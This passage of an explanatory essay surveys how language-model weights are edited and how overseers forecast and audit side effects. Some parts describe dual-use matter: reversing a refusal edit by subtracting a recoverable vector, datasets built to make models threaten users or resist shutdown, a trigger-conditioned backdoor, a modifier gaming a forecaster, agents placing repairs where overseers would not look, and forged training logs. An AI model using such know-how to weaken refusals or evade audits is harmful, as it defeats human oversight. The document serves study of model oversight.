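The modifier still has to choose k and v. ROME sets k to the average key over 50 short random lead-ins to the subject's name. It finds v by gradient search, looking for a value that makes the model give the new answer while penalizing changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". The penalty is needed because the key represents the subject, not the question, so the edit changes the matrix's output whenever the model processes the name, even if the user asks who designed the tower.

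A case with two dimensions shows the side effects in numbers. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and suppose the modifier wants the key k = (1, 0) to give v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1), and the smallest change, written row by row, is

ΔW = [[−1, 0], [1, 0]]

The size of the weight change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 1.41. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to k, so its output doesn't move. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with k, so its output moves by (−0.6, 0.6).

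### Protecting other facts by projection

Suppose (0.6, 0.8) stands for a fact that must stay as it is. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect such facts with a projection. They collect the protected keys in a matrix K₀ and construct a matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. If the modifier applies ΔW·P in place of ΔW, then

(W + ΔW·P)K₀ = WK₀

and the outputs for all the protected keys stay exactly the same. With one protected key p of length 1, P is the identity minus ppᵀ, which here is [[0.64, −0.48], [−0.48, 0.36]]. The smallest change that still sends k to v, while using only the directions P allows, is

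(v − Wk)(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk) = [[−1, 0.75], [1, −0.75]]

(AlphaEdit also penalises the size of the change, which this example leaves out.)

| Key | Original output | After the smallest edit | After the edit that protects (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The protection works, but the size of the change grows from 1.41 to 1.77, and the output for the key (0, 1), which the simpler edit left alone, now changes by (0.75, −0.75). The change still has rank 1, but it alters all four weights instead of two. Exact protection covers only the listed keys and combinations of them, at that layer. *MuEdit* (2026) describes the projection as preserving existing associations "at the edited linear map".

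Protecting more keys leaves fewer directions in which to edit. In the example, protecting (0, 1) as well would leave none. The same problem arises in real models, because Fang and colleagues build K₀ from 100,000 facts and each key has far fewer than 100,000 entries. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that such a collection typically fills every direction, so strictly speaking no edit is allowed. Fang and colleagues get round this by treating directions in which the protected keys are very weak as if they were empty, so each edit slightly disturbs the protected facts. Liu and colleagues found that this disturbance kept growing over 2,000 successive edits to a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, and that it often exceeded the disturbance from MEMIT, a successor to ROME that offers no such guarantee. The guarantee is also approximate because the keys are a finite sample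 of what the model knows (*FedAlphaEdit*, 2026).

AlphaEdit is still a big improvement on its predecessors in Fang and colleagues' own tests. After 2,000 edits to the same kind of model, it succeeded on 98.9 per cent of the edited facts, compared with 65.7 per cent for MEMIT. But its score for leaving other facts alone fell to 67.9, from 89.5 before any editing, while MEMIT's fell to 51.6. An overseer who had read only the theorem, under which outputs on preserved knowledge are unchanged, would not have expected a drop of more than 20 points. It is also not settled whether the projection is responsible for what AlphaEdit does preserve, and *FisherEdit* (2026) sets out to separate its effect from those of the size penalty and the threshold.

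In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a sequence of edits of this general type can also make a model less safe, even when every edited fact is harmless. Liu and colleagues' own method reintroduces a penalty for disturbing protected facts, adds earlier edits to the protected list, and remains effective after 10,000 edits. This controls side effects better but no longer guarantees that there are none.

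### Restricting an edit to a circuit

Developers also want changes to broader behaviours, such as refusing requests for help with crime, to be confined to a known part of the network. These behaviours have no single key. Kasliwal and colleagues start from the weight arithmetic that produced the sycophancy direction and restrict which weights can change.

To find those weights, Kasliwal and colleagues run the original model on a set of harmful prompts. They run each prompt twice, once followed by the opening words of a refusal and once by the opening words of a compliant answer. An attribution method then estimates how much each MLP output channel contributes to the difference in the model's next-token probabilities. (A channel corresponds to a fixed slice of an MLP matrix.) They average each channel's scores over many prompts, and the top 15 or 20 per cent of channels across all layers form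 the "circuit".

They then train one copy of the model to refuse the harmful prompts and another to comply, setting the gradient to zero for every weight outside the circuit. With θ₀ for the original weights and θ₊ and θ₋ for the two copies, the modified model is

θ₀ + α(θ₊ − θ₋)

They try values of the strength α from 0.1 to 3 and choose the one that produces the most refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones within a limit.

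The circuit typically covers less than 5 per cent of the model's parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, it contains 25,395 of the 126,976 eligible channels, or more than 100 million weights. The edit is therefore a small share of the network, but it is too large for anyone to inspect weight by weight.

On that model, the restriction clearly helped with requests about crime. The original model refused 42.2 per cent of harmful requests and 1.2 per cent of harmless ones. The restricted edit raised these rates to 83.6 and 2.6 per cent. When the same procedure was free to change every MLP output matrix, the rates were 86.0 and 15.4 per cent, so the restricted edit refused almost as many harmful requests and far fewer harmless ones. This is good evidence that confinement can reduce a side effect, but it doesn't always do so. For sexual content on the same model, both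 edited versions refused about 64 per cent of harmful requests, and the restricted one refused more harmless requests (7.2 per cent against 3.8).

As a control, Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the edit on the lowest-scoring channels. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model then refused harmful requests less often than after the original edit, by about 20 percentage points on average. On Gemma-3-4B, the gap was much smaller for some topics, such as sexual content (70.6 against 74.2 per cent).

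The edit's effects on behaviour were much less local than its changes to the weights. Kasliwal and colleagues built a separate circuit for each of five kinds of harm, and any two circuits had more than half of their combined channels in common. On a separate benchmark of unsafe requests, editing the Llama model to refuse help with crime also raised its refusal rate from 50 to 90 per cent for health requests and from 65 to 100 per cent for legal ones. A company that wanted a stricter policy on crime alone would have changed its policy on medical and legal questions too, although a safety team might welcome the extra refusals. The edit for sexual content also lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions from 73.9 to 65.4, while scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Kasliwal and colleagues list off-target effects among the method's limitations, and they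 ran each experiment with only one random seed.

They call the edit "auditable", meaning that an auditor can verify which weights changed and by how much. They plan to publish the edited models but restrict access to the circuits and the difference vectors, because subtracting such a vector from a model instead of adding it would weaken the model's refusals. This precaution looks weak because the original Llama and Gemma models are available to download. An attacker can make the same comparison as an auditor, subtracting the original weights from the edited ones, to recover the vector up to its scale and reverse its effect.

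### Turning a steering direction into edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, need no further training once they have a steering vector. They compute one for the attention output and one for the MLP output of each layer, from responses with and without the desired behaviour. Instead of adding these vectors at run time, Steer2Edit uses them to decide how to change individual attention heads and MLP neurons, giving each component a rank-1 edit:

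ΔWᵢ = λᵢ v̂ᵢ k̂ᵢᵀ

Here v̂ᵢ is the steering direction, k̂ᵢ determines which inputs trigger the edit, and λᵢ is its strength. The derivation has three steps.

1. The edit may move the component's output only along the steering direction. For a rank-1 change, this forces the output direction to be v̂ᵢ.
2. The edit should act most on the inputs for which the component already pushes along that direction. Sun and colleagues prove that setting k̂ᵢ along Wᵢᵀvᵢ makes the two match as closely as possible.
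3. The strength depends on gᵢ, the cosine similarity between the steering direction and the component's average output. Components with a weak connection to the behaviour get no edit at all:

λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) × max(|gᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

The settings ρ and α control the overall size of the edit and how many components it leaves unchanged. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, the threshold ρα is 0.16. A head with g = 0.20 gets a strength of 1, one with g = −0.18 gets −0.5, and one with g = 0.10 is unchanged.

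Putting the first two steps together gives a simple description of what happens to each component. Along the steering direction, its new output is its old output multiplied by

1 + λᵢ / ‖Wᵢᵀv̂ᵢ‖

and in every other direction its output is unchanged. The edit works like a set of volume controls, turning up the components that already push towards the behaviour and turning down those that push against it.

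Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit on six models, two for each of three aims. At the same level of general performance, it did 17.2 per cent better than the best steering method at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), 9.8 per cent better on truthfulness and 12.2 per cent better at shortening the model's reasoning.

"Interpretable" here means a reader can see which heads and neurons the method edited, and how strongly. Sun and colleagues plot the strengths as a map of the network. The edits for safety and truthfulness fall mostly on a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning spread over MLP neurons in many layers. If that is right, some behaviours can't be confined to a small part of the network.

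The map shows where the method put its edits, and the settings influence how sparse those edits are. In their final search, Sun and colleagues tried values of α between 0.05 and 0.20 for reasoning length, and between 0.30 and 0.95 for truthfulness. Higher values leave more components unedited. They chose these ranges because they worked, so the contrast has some basis, but it isn't an independent measurement of where the behaviour resides.

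The channels in Kasliwal and colleagues' refusal circuits for Llama-3.1-8B lie mainly in the early layers and the last one, and they report that attribution is strongest on MLP outputs. By contrast, Sun and colleagues' safety edits to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B barely change the MLP neurons and are concentrated in attention heads in later layers. Differences between the models may explain some of this. Still, both groups made their models refuse more, so a successful edit doesn't show that its author has found the one place where refusal happens.

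### Weight-space programming, checked against physics

In weight-space programming, a very recent approach, a general-purpose language model reads another network's weights and writes new ones directly from a description in words, without gradient training. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers at MIT introduced the term in a blog post on 2 November 2026. One early edit changed 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights in a small language model, or 0.016 per cent, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Changing a few weights can therefore alter behaviour greatly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that edits like this may come from search rather than understanding. *WeightBench* (2026) concludes that language models still lack the precision to patch networks without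 serious collateral damage.

For most language-model edits, it is hard to say how the model should behave on an untested input, but physics sometimes supplies the answer. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, 2026) studies OmniLearned, a network that classifies jets, the narrow sprays of particles produced in collisions. A sound classifier should be infrared-safe, meaning that adding a particle with almost no energy barely changes its output. OmniLearned failed this test. At a setting where it recognised 80 per cent of the jets from W bosons, adding one photon with 0.1 per cent of the jet's momentum cut the figure to 54 per cent.

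Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues traced the flaw to the training data. Two of the datasets had different thresholds for recording faint neutral particles, and the network had learned to treat such a particle as a sign that the jet came from the other dataset. In the smallest version of the network, one attention head placed 57 per cent of its attention on the added photon. Resetting that head's output to what it was without the photon removed 58 per cent of the effect, and two more heads accounted for most of the rest.

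They compared three repairs. The first was fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. For the second, they found the direction that signals a faint neutral particle at each of the three heads and removed it from the weights that determine what the head attends to. This used the same kind of projection as AlphaEdit, but to delete a direction instead of protecting it. For the third, they gave the weights to agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, which could make at most 50 queries to an evaluation tool. The agents could look up the desired output for any jet, but nobody told them what the flaw was or where to find it.

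| Repair | Free parameters changed | Flaw remaining (original = 1) | Response to real changes in the jet (original = 1) | Flaw remaining in the largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 63,240 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Removing the located directions | 1,533 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Agents' edits (median run) | 10,122 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 0.04 |

The figures are for the smallest version, except in the last column. The count of free parameters takes rank into account, so it is closer to a count of directions than of weights.

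To check for side effects, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues widened the jets, raised the particles' momenta or altered how the momentum was shared out, and compared each repaired network's response with the original's. The repair with the fewest parameters and the clearest explanation did the most damage, weakening the response by 22 per cent. None of these repairs changed accuracy on ordinary jets by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the damage.

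The agents mostly didn't edit the head that the researchers had located. Instead, they usually built a small detector for faint neutral particles in an early MLP block and then hid those particles from the attention heads. An overseer who expected the repair at the known site of the flaw would have looked in the wrong place, although comparing the weight files would have shown where the repair was.

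The same instructions also produced very different edits. Across three runs on the smallest network, the best edits ranged from 142 to 10,267 free parameters, and the remaining error varied by a factor of three. OmniLearned has a second output that generates jets. The agents were not allowed to edit this generator, but it depends on the layers they changed. In the medium-sized version, two of the three runs repaired the classifier and left the flaw at full strength in the generator.

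Confinement also became harder as the network grew. In the largest version, the most important head accounted for only 25 per cent of the flaw, and removing the directions at four heads left more than half of it in place. That version has 0.4 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as the Llama model in which Kasliwal and colleagues mapped refusal.

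## The view that side effects must be predictable beforehand

On this view, an overseer understands a change to the extent that she can predict its consequences before anyone measures them, because she cares what the modified model will do when people use it. A good rationale or a short list of edited weights is useful only if it helps her make that prediction. People who hold this view would say that nobody had really understood the jet classifier's smallest repair, which had the clearest explanation but did the most damage, because Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues discovered the damage only by measuring it.

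Forecasts also have practical uses. A developer who learns in advance that a change will probably weaken refusals can drop the change, pick different data or focus testing on refusals. After a hundred forecasts, an overseer also knows how often a method has been right, which she could not learn from well-written rationales.

A forecast counts only if the forecaster states it before the measurement. It must list the behaviours, the size and direction of the change in each, and an error rate. "This shouldn't affect much else" has none of these. The railway engineer could have written that the rate of wrong answers about ticket refunds would rise by less than one percentage point, that answers about opening hours would stay the same, and that one in twenty of her earlier forecasts had been wrong. Her colleagues could have tested the claim about refunds in an afternoon.

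The timing of a prediction matters because someone who has already tested a modified model can present the results as a forecast. The forecast may be accurate, but that doesn't show that they can predict behaviours nobody has tested. *HypoLoop* (2026) describes a system that records its predictions about weight edits before the outcomes are known, then uses those outcomes to revise its plans.

### A matrix of side effects

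Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to produce such forecasts for steering. They steer by changing the activations h at one layer to

h′ = h + α n̄ v

Here v is the steering direction, with length 1, and n̄ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, so α is the steering strength relative to that length. For each behaviour, they computed v in the usual way, from about 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They added the vector at every token of the prompt and the reply.

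Ong and colleagues fixed a list of 67 behaviours in advance, including asking clarifying questions, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. They used three open models with roughly 4 to 12 billion parameters. In Gemma-3-4B, 52 of the steering directions reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, compared with 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. They steered with only those directions but measured all 67 behaviours each time.

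Each steered model answered 96 prompts, ranging from "Book me a flight" to requests that might be harmful, at five strengths and with four replies per strength. Another language model scored every reply on every behaviour, in most cases from 1 to 4. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour j as the strength α of steering towards behaviour i increased. The average slope of these lines is one entry in the cross-effect matrix:

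Mᵢⱼ = average over prompts of (change in the score for j per unit of α, when steering i)

Multiplying an entry by the width of the range of α gives the total change in score. The full matrix took about 128,000 replies per model.

With so many entries, some will differ from zero by luck. The matrix for each Gemma model has 3,432 pairs to test, so the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about 170 apparent side effects even if steering had none. Ong and colleagues therefore divided each average slope by its standard error,

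tᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ / (σᵢⱼ / √P)

where P is the number of prompts and σᵢⱼ is the spread of the slopes across them. They then applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted effects to 5 per cent, and treated all other entries as zero. As a control, they steered along random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength, which moved the scores by only about 0.007 points. When they rebuilt the matrix from two separate sets of prompts, the two versions ranked the effects in a similar order, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.86.

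Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs passed the test, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Most effects were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but steering Gemma-3-4B towards clearer explanations of policy raised its initiative by 1.09 points. One pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation: replies became either more elaborate or terser, and many behaviours changed with them. On the two Gemma models, the effects on safety behaviours mostly fell outside this pattern, so an overseer who saw longer answers couldn't guess from them what had happened to refusals.

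The scores are the weakest part of the evidence. A second judge model from a different family agreed closely with the first. But when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the two sets of ratings agreed well enough to meet the preset standard on only four. The matrix reliably records what judge models detect, which may differ from what a customer would notice.

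### Forecasting the direction of an effect

An obvious shortcut is to compare the steering directions. If the directions for brevity and refusal have a cosine similarity near zero, a developer might conclude that making the model briefer will leave its refusals alone. But similarity is symmetric:

cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = cos(vⱼ, vᵢ)

A symmetric measure has to give the same forecast for the effect of steering towards behaviour i on behaviour j as for the effect of steering towards j on i. Ong and colleagues found that, where both effects were real, they had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of pairs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Any symmetric measure must get one of these two effects wrong.

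Even the best version of the shortcut explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in effects on behaviours left out of the fitting. The best version also differed between models, and nobody could have known which to pick without first measuring the matrix. The shortcut did not help predict refusals, since directions more similar to the refusal direction did not tend to increase refusals more.

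Ong and colleagues' own method, propagation, represents the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It needs only unsteered replies, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model, and has three steps.

1. For each behaviour j, they train a probe rⱼ, a direction that recognises the behaviour from the activations four or five layers after the steering.
2. They fit a matrix T that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steered layer.
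3. They carry the steering direction forward with T and check how far it points along the probe:

forecast for the effect of i on j = (T vᵢ) · rⱼ

A two-dimensional example shows how this can give a different answer for the effect of behaviour 1 on behaviour 2 than for the reverse. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), with the same two vectors as probes, and let T, written row by row, be [[1, 0.5], [−0.5, 1]]. Then T v₁ = (1, −0.5), so steering behaviour 1 suppresses behaviour 2. But T v₂ = (0.5, 1), so steering behaviour 2 amplifies behaviour 1. The cosine similarity of v₁ and v₂ is zero, so the shortcut would forecast no effect either way.

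Ong and colleagues flagged the tenth of pairs with the largest forecast effects. The forecast direction was right for 68 to 78 per cent of them, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity got the direction right for 66 to 75 per cent of the pairs it flagged, and a matched comparison could not distinguish the two methods. A symmetric measure such as cosine similarity can do well on most pairs because their effects have the same sign both ways.

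Propagation has a clearer advantage over cosine similarity in ranking all the side effects of a new steering direction. Its forecast rankings had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured rankings, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect method to a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. Propagation also works for behaviours that have no usable steering direction of their own.

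For a safety decision, the missed effects are a bigger problem than the wrong directions. The tenth of pairs that the method flagged contained only 18 to 23 per cent of the largest tenth of effects, while random flagging would have caught 10 per cent. Any pair has a 10 per cent chance of being among the largest effects before the forecast is made, and a pair the method doesn't flag still has a chance of almost 9 per cent. An overseer can use the forecast to decide what to test first, but it gives her almost no reason to leave any pair untested.

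Forecasting the wrong direction can also do harm, because a safety team that expects refusals to get stronger may test them less. When a flagged effect was large, the forecast direction was right at least 90 per cent of the time, but nobody can tell which flagged effects are large without measuring them. The method also ranks effects without giving their size, so an overseer can't use it to show that refusals will fall by less than some limit.

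### From steering to permanent changes

A developer can store a constant steering vector as a bias. By Xu and colleagues' formula, this is equivalent to steering at run time, so the method carries over exactly.

Most weight differences are harder, because what they add to a layer's output, ΔW·x, varies with the input x. If a developer changes one matrix that writes to the residual stream, the natural extension of the forecast is

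average over inputs of (T ΔW x) · rⱼ

For a rank-1 adapter, ΔW = baᵀ, and this becomes

(average of aᵀx) × (T b) · rⱼ

The adapter's push along b has strength aᵀx, which could be positive for questions about code and negative for questions about medicine. The adapter would then amplify a behaviour in one setting and suppress it in the other, and the forecast of its average effect could be zero. A useful forecast would need a separate figure for each setting.

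Fine-tuning that changes many layers may also alter how the model passes information forward and represents behaviours, which T and the probes describe for the original model. Some weight changes also have no equivalent in steering. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) considers a block that adds F(x) to its input x. Fine-tuning the block changes only F(x), while steering after the block affects the whole sum x + F(x), so the two can produce different functions.

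Ong and colleagues tested only steering at run time. To find the error rate for permanent changes, someone would have to make dozens of modified models, forecast the side effects of each and then measure the full list of behaviours. Even then, the approach would require the weight change ΔW, which doesn't exist until training is over.

### Forecasting from the training data

A forecast made before fine-tuning has to start from the training data. One approach uses persona vectors, steering directions for character traits such as sycophancy. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cites 2025 work as showing that these vectors predict the personality shifts that follow narrow fine-tuning.

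A developer can also run training data through the original model and check how far its activations lie along each vector. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applies eight persona vectors to two kinds of text that train false facts into a model. Only the sycophancy vector separated the two kinds for all seven facts. This screening also can't flag a trait outside the eight. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) instead searches the data for the concepts that best separate preferred answers from rejected ones, treats them as hypotheses about what the model will learn, and tests them by training.

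Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, simulate training by steering the original model. They average its activations over the training examples, add a multiple of this average to its activations while it answers test questions, and use its answers as the forecast. In one experiment, the training sets looked harmless but were built to give the model a particular preference. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named each favourite.

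| Favourite | Original model (%) | Forecast (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction, but its size is far off. The forecast for New York has the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8 per cent, which suggests that the drop had little to do with the content of the biased data.

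The timing is also a problem, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of steering strengths and reported "the best result" as their prediction. Unless they had a rule for choosing the strength before they knew the outcome, their predictions are not forecasts in the sense required here. Still, the method takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, and it could be useful for comparing datasets if someone set such a rule in advance.

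Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, properly separate forecasts from outcomes. They built more than 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure, by more than harmless fine-tuning does. They tested forecasters on datasets and models not used to develop them, including the five most capable models.

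Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for the probability of a failure. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on AUROC, the chance that a forecaster ranks a case where the failure appeared above one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues' system scored 0.801. In that system, a language model searches the dataset and rates how coherently the examples push towards each failure. A simple statistical model combines this rating with how broadly the examples push across all the failures, how common the failure is after fine-tuning in general, and how often the original model already shows it.

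The system's probabilities were also well calibrated, so an overseer could treat a forecast of 30 per cent as roughly a 30 per cent chance of failure. On a test set where half the cases developed the failure, the system was right 69.7 per cent of the time. In the original test set, about 22 per cent of cases developed it. At that rate, if the system errs equally often on both outcomes, about one in nine of the cases it clears would still develop the failure. This reduces the risk, but not enough to replace testing. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions and trained on only 1,000 examples at a time, so the error rate may not hold for open conversation or for a company's much larger training runs.

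The hardest cases are datasets that look ordinary. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite a real example, in which data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made it more dishonest, and this was discovered only after deployment. They built an automated search for more such datasets. In one version, a language model writes a dataset, the system fine-tunes a small model on it, and the search keeps and modifies the datasets that produce a chosen behaviour, look natural and have effects that other models fail to guess. This and three other methods produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including threatening the user and resisting shutdown.

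Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick a behaviour that each would cause. They were right 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because many datasets cause several of the eight behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 per cent. The search selected for datasets whose effects are hard to predict by reading them, so these figures understate how predictable ordinary fine-tuning is. But they show that a careful person can read a dataset, find nothing wrong and approve something harmful.

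The data alone may not determine the outcome either. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how far a trained persona spreads beyond its training domain depends on which layers the developer updates. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that when versions of a model saved at different points in its original training were fine-tuned on the same insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. A forecast should therefore specify the original model and the training method as well as the data.

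A forecast should also give the conditions under which a behaviour will appear. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 500 examples in which a trigger came before a malicious reply and 500 in which the same questions, without the trigger, got normal replies. The bad character increased sharply with the trigger and stayed near its original level without it. A forecast of "no change on ordinary questions" would have been correct, but it would not have helped an overseer who was worried about that trigger.

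### One recipe, many models

Two runs of the same fine-tuning can also turn out differently, because randomness can affect things like the order of the examples or the starting values of new weights. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) defines a recipe as everything that determines the result of training except the random draw: the original model, the data, the procedure and settings, the software and the rules for what varies at random. A checkpoint is the model that one run produces. A forecast made before training is about the recipe rather than the particular checkpoint that customers use.

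Choi and colleagues trained models to detect made-up answers, using 36 recipes and running each one 59 times. They counted a run as a failure if its accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of answer, fell below 70 per cent. One recipe had a mean score of 88.4 per cent, but most of its runs scored about 97 per cent and 12 failed, several of them doing little better than chance. Almost no run scored near the mean, so a correct forecast of the recipe's average would have been wrong for nearly every model it produced.

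They propose that developers publish a recipe card, which gives the number of runs, the number of failures and an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a recipe fails with probability ε. The chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − ε)ᴺ. To claim, with at most a probability δ of being wrong, that the failure rate is no higher than ε, a developer with no failures needs

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε)

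With both ε and δ at 10 per cent, that means 22 runs, and with both at 1 per cent, 459. Five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 37 per cent. In a sample of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, only three had documentation that gave results from more than one run, and none stated how often runs fail.

These experiments measured accuracy on a task, not changes in safety traits, so the failure rates don't apply directly to those traits. There is some evidence of the same problem with side effects, since Ye and colleagues found that some of their datasets did not reproduce the side effect when they repeated the fine-tuning. The formula for N would also apply to a claim that a recipe rarely weakens refusals beyond a set limit, but 459 training runs of a large commercial model would be prohibitively expensive.

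How much predicting side effects beforehand matters depends on what the overseer is approving. If she is approving one finished checkpoint, she can test it directly, and should do so even if the training recipe has a good record. If she is approving a service that retrains a model for every customer, or planned retraining of a medical device, the models don't exist yet, and the recipe's record is the best evidence available.

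### Prediction without understanding

A side effect can be predicted without anyone understanding why it happens, as two of the forecasts above show. In Ong and colleagues' data, a list of the behaviours that steering usually affects most was better than propagation at identifying the largest side effects, even though the list ignored which behaviour was being steered. Compiling that list required the measured matrix. Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's 86 per cent came from frequently answering "resisting shutdown", which was correct for 67 per cent of the datasets in the study.

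Those who put prediction first can reply that an overseer may not need to know why a change causes a side effect. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, because they had seen what it did for patients. Someone deciding whether a bank may update its assistant needs to know whether the assistant will start giving out account details, and a prediction method that is right 99 times in 100 would be more useful for that than a convincing theory with no track record. This reply seems right for routine changes, where the original model and training recipe are the same and the data is similar.

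A track record is weaker evidence when the next change differs from the earlier ones, because an error rate holds only for cases like those that produced it. One of Choi and colleagues' procedures, based on a small language model called BERT, had no failures in 59 runs on questions and answers but failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues. The first 59 results gave no sign that this would happen. Someone who knew why such runs fail might have predicted it, which is the best practical reason to want understanding as well as a track record.

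A dishonest modifier can create such a difference on purpose. Ye and colleagues' search already rewards datasets whose side effects other models fail to predict, and a modifier could run the same search against the overseer's forecaster. Even a forecaster with a good record on honest developers' data could have a far higher error rate on a dataset chosen this way.

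## The view that an outsider must be able to check the change

The railway engineer hid the travel insurance, and neither her explanation nor the file comparison revealed it. She could also have supplied a forecast whose excellent track record came only from edits where she had nothing to hide. A regulator who relied on any of these would be relying on the engineer.

The best reason to insist on auditability is that the modifier usually supplies the explanation of a change, its location in the weights and the forecast of its effects. The modifier has paid for the change and wants to release it. If nobody else can check these claims, a regulator has little more than the modifier's word. Honest modifiers need checking too, because an engineer can run the wrong script or upload the wrong file and still believe her report is accurate. A company that expects a check also has less reason to lie.

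An overseer can only audit a stated claim, so calling a change "auditable" means little unless we specify which claim she can check and what access she needs.

### Files, procedures, data and behaviour

| Claim | Example | Access the check needs | What a true claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which files changed | "Only one matrix differs" | Both complete sets of files, or trustworthy fingerprints of them | What the new numbers do |
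| Which procedure the modifier ran | "I fine-tuned for 300 steps with this script" | Records and computing power to repeat the run, or a cryptographic proof | Whether the procedure works |
| Which data went in | "I used no customers' letters" | The training data, and a reason to think nothing is missing | What the model learned from the data |
| What the result does | "It doesn't recommend our insurance" | Queries to the model that customers use | Behaviour on prompts nobody tried |

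The files are the easiest to check. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same fingerprint. If the railway company publishes a hash of every matrix before and after the edit, an auditor who later receives the files can confirm that they match the published hashes. A regulator without the files can see that only one hash changed, though she has to trust that the company computed the hashes from the model it runs. The comparison should cover more than the weights, because a faulty chat template (the fixed text wrapped around each user's message) can change the answers while every weight stays the same.

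Behaviour is the only one of the four that an overseer with query-only access can check without help. The procedure and the data are harder to check because the change has already been made, and the finished model may not preserve evidence of them.

### Why the weights can't show which data produced them

Suppose a customer asks the railway company to delete her complaint letters, which it used as training data. The company replies that it has retrained the model without them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that she can't confirm this from the weights, or even from a complete training log.

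Their argument starts from how training updates the weights. At each step, the usual algorithm takes a batch of b examples and computes

new w = w − η × (1/b) Σᵢ ∇L(w, xᵢ)

where w is the list of weights, η sets the size of the step, and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error on example xᵢ grows fastest. Only the average gradient affects the weights. Imagine a model with one weight and a batch of two letters, the customer's and someone else's, with gradients 2 and 4. The average is 3. Two letters from other people with gradients 1 and 5 also average 3, so they move the weight to exactly the same place. The company could swap in the second pair wherever the log mentions her letter. It would then have a log that never mentions her, for a model it hadn't changed at all.

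Thudi and colleagues call this forging. A verifier checks a log by repeating each step and accepting it if the resulting weights are within some tolerance ε of the recorded ones. She needs a tolerance because different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently. Large batches make forging easier. If σ² is the variance of the update from a single example, summed over all the weights, then for a random batch

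P(distance from the average update ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

As the batch size b grows, almost every batch gives almost the same update, so substitutes become easy to find. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, someone could replace some datasets with others that share no examples with them and still produce a log that passes.

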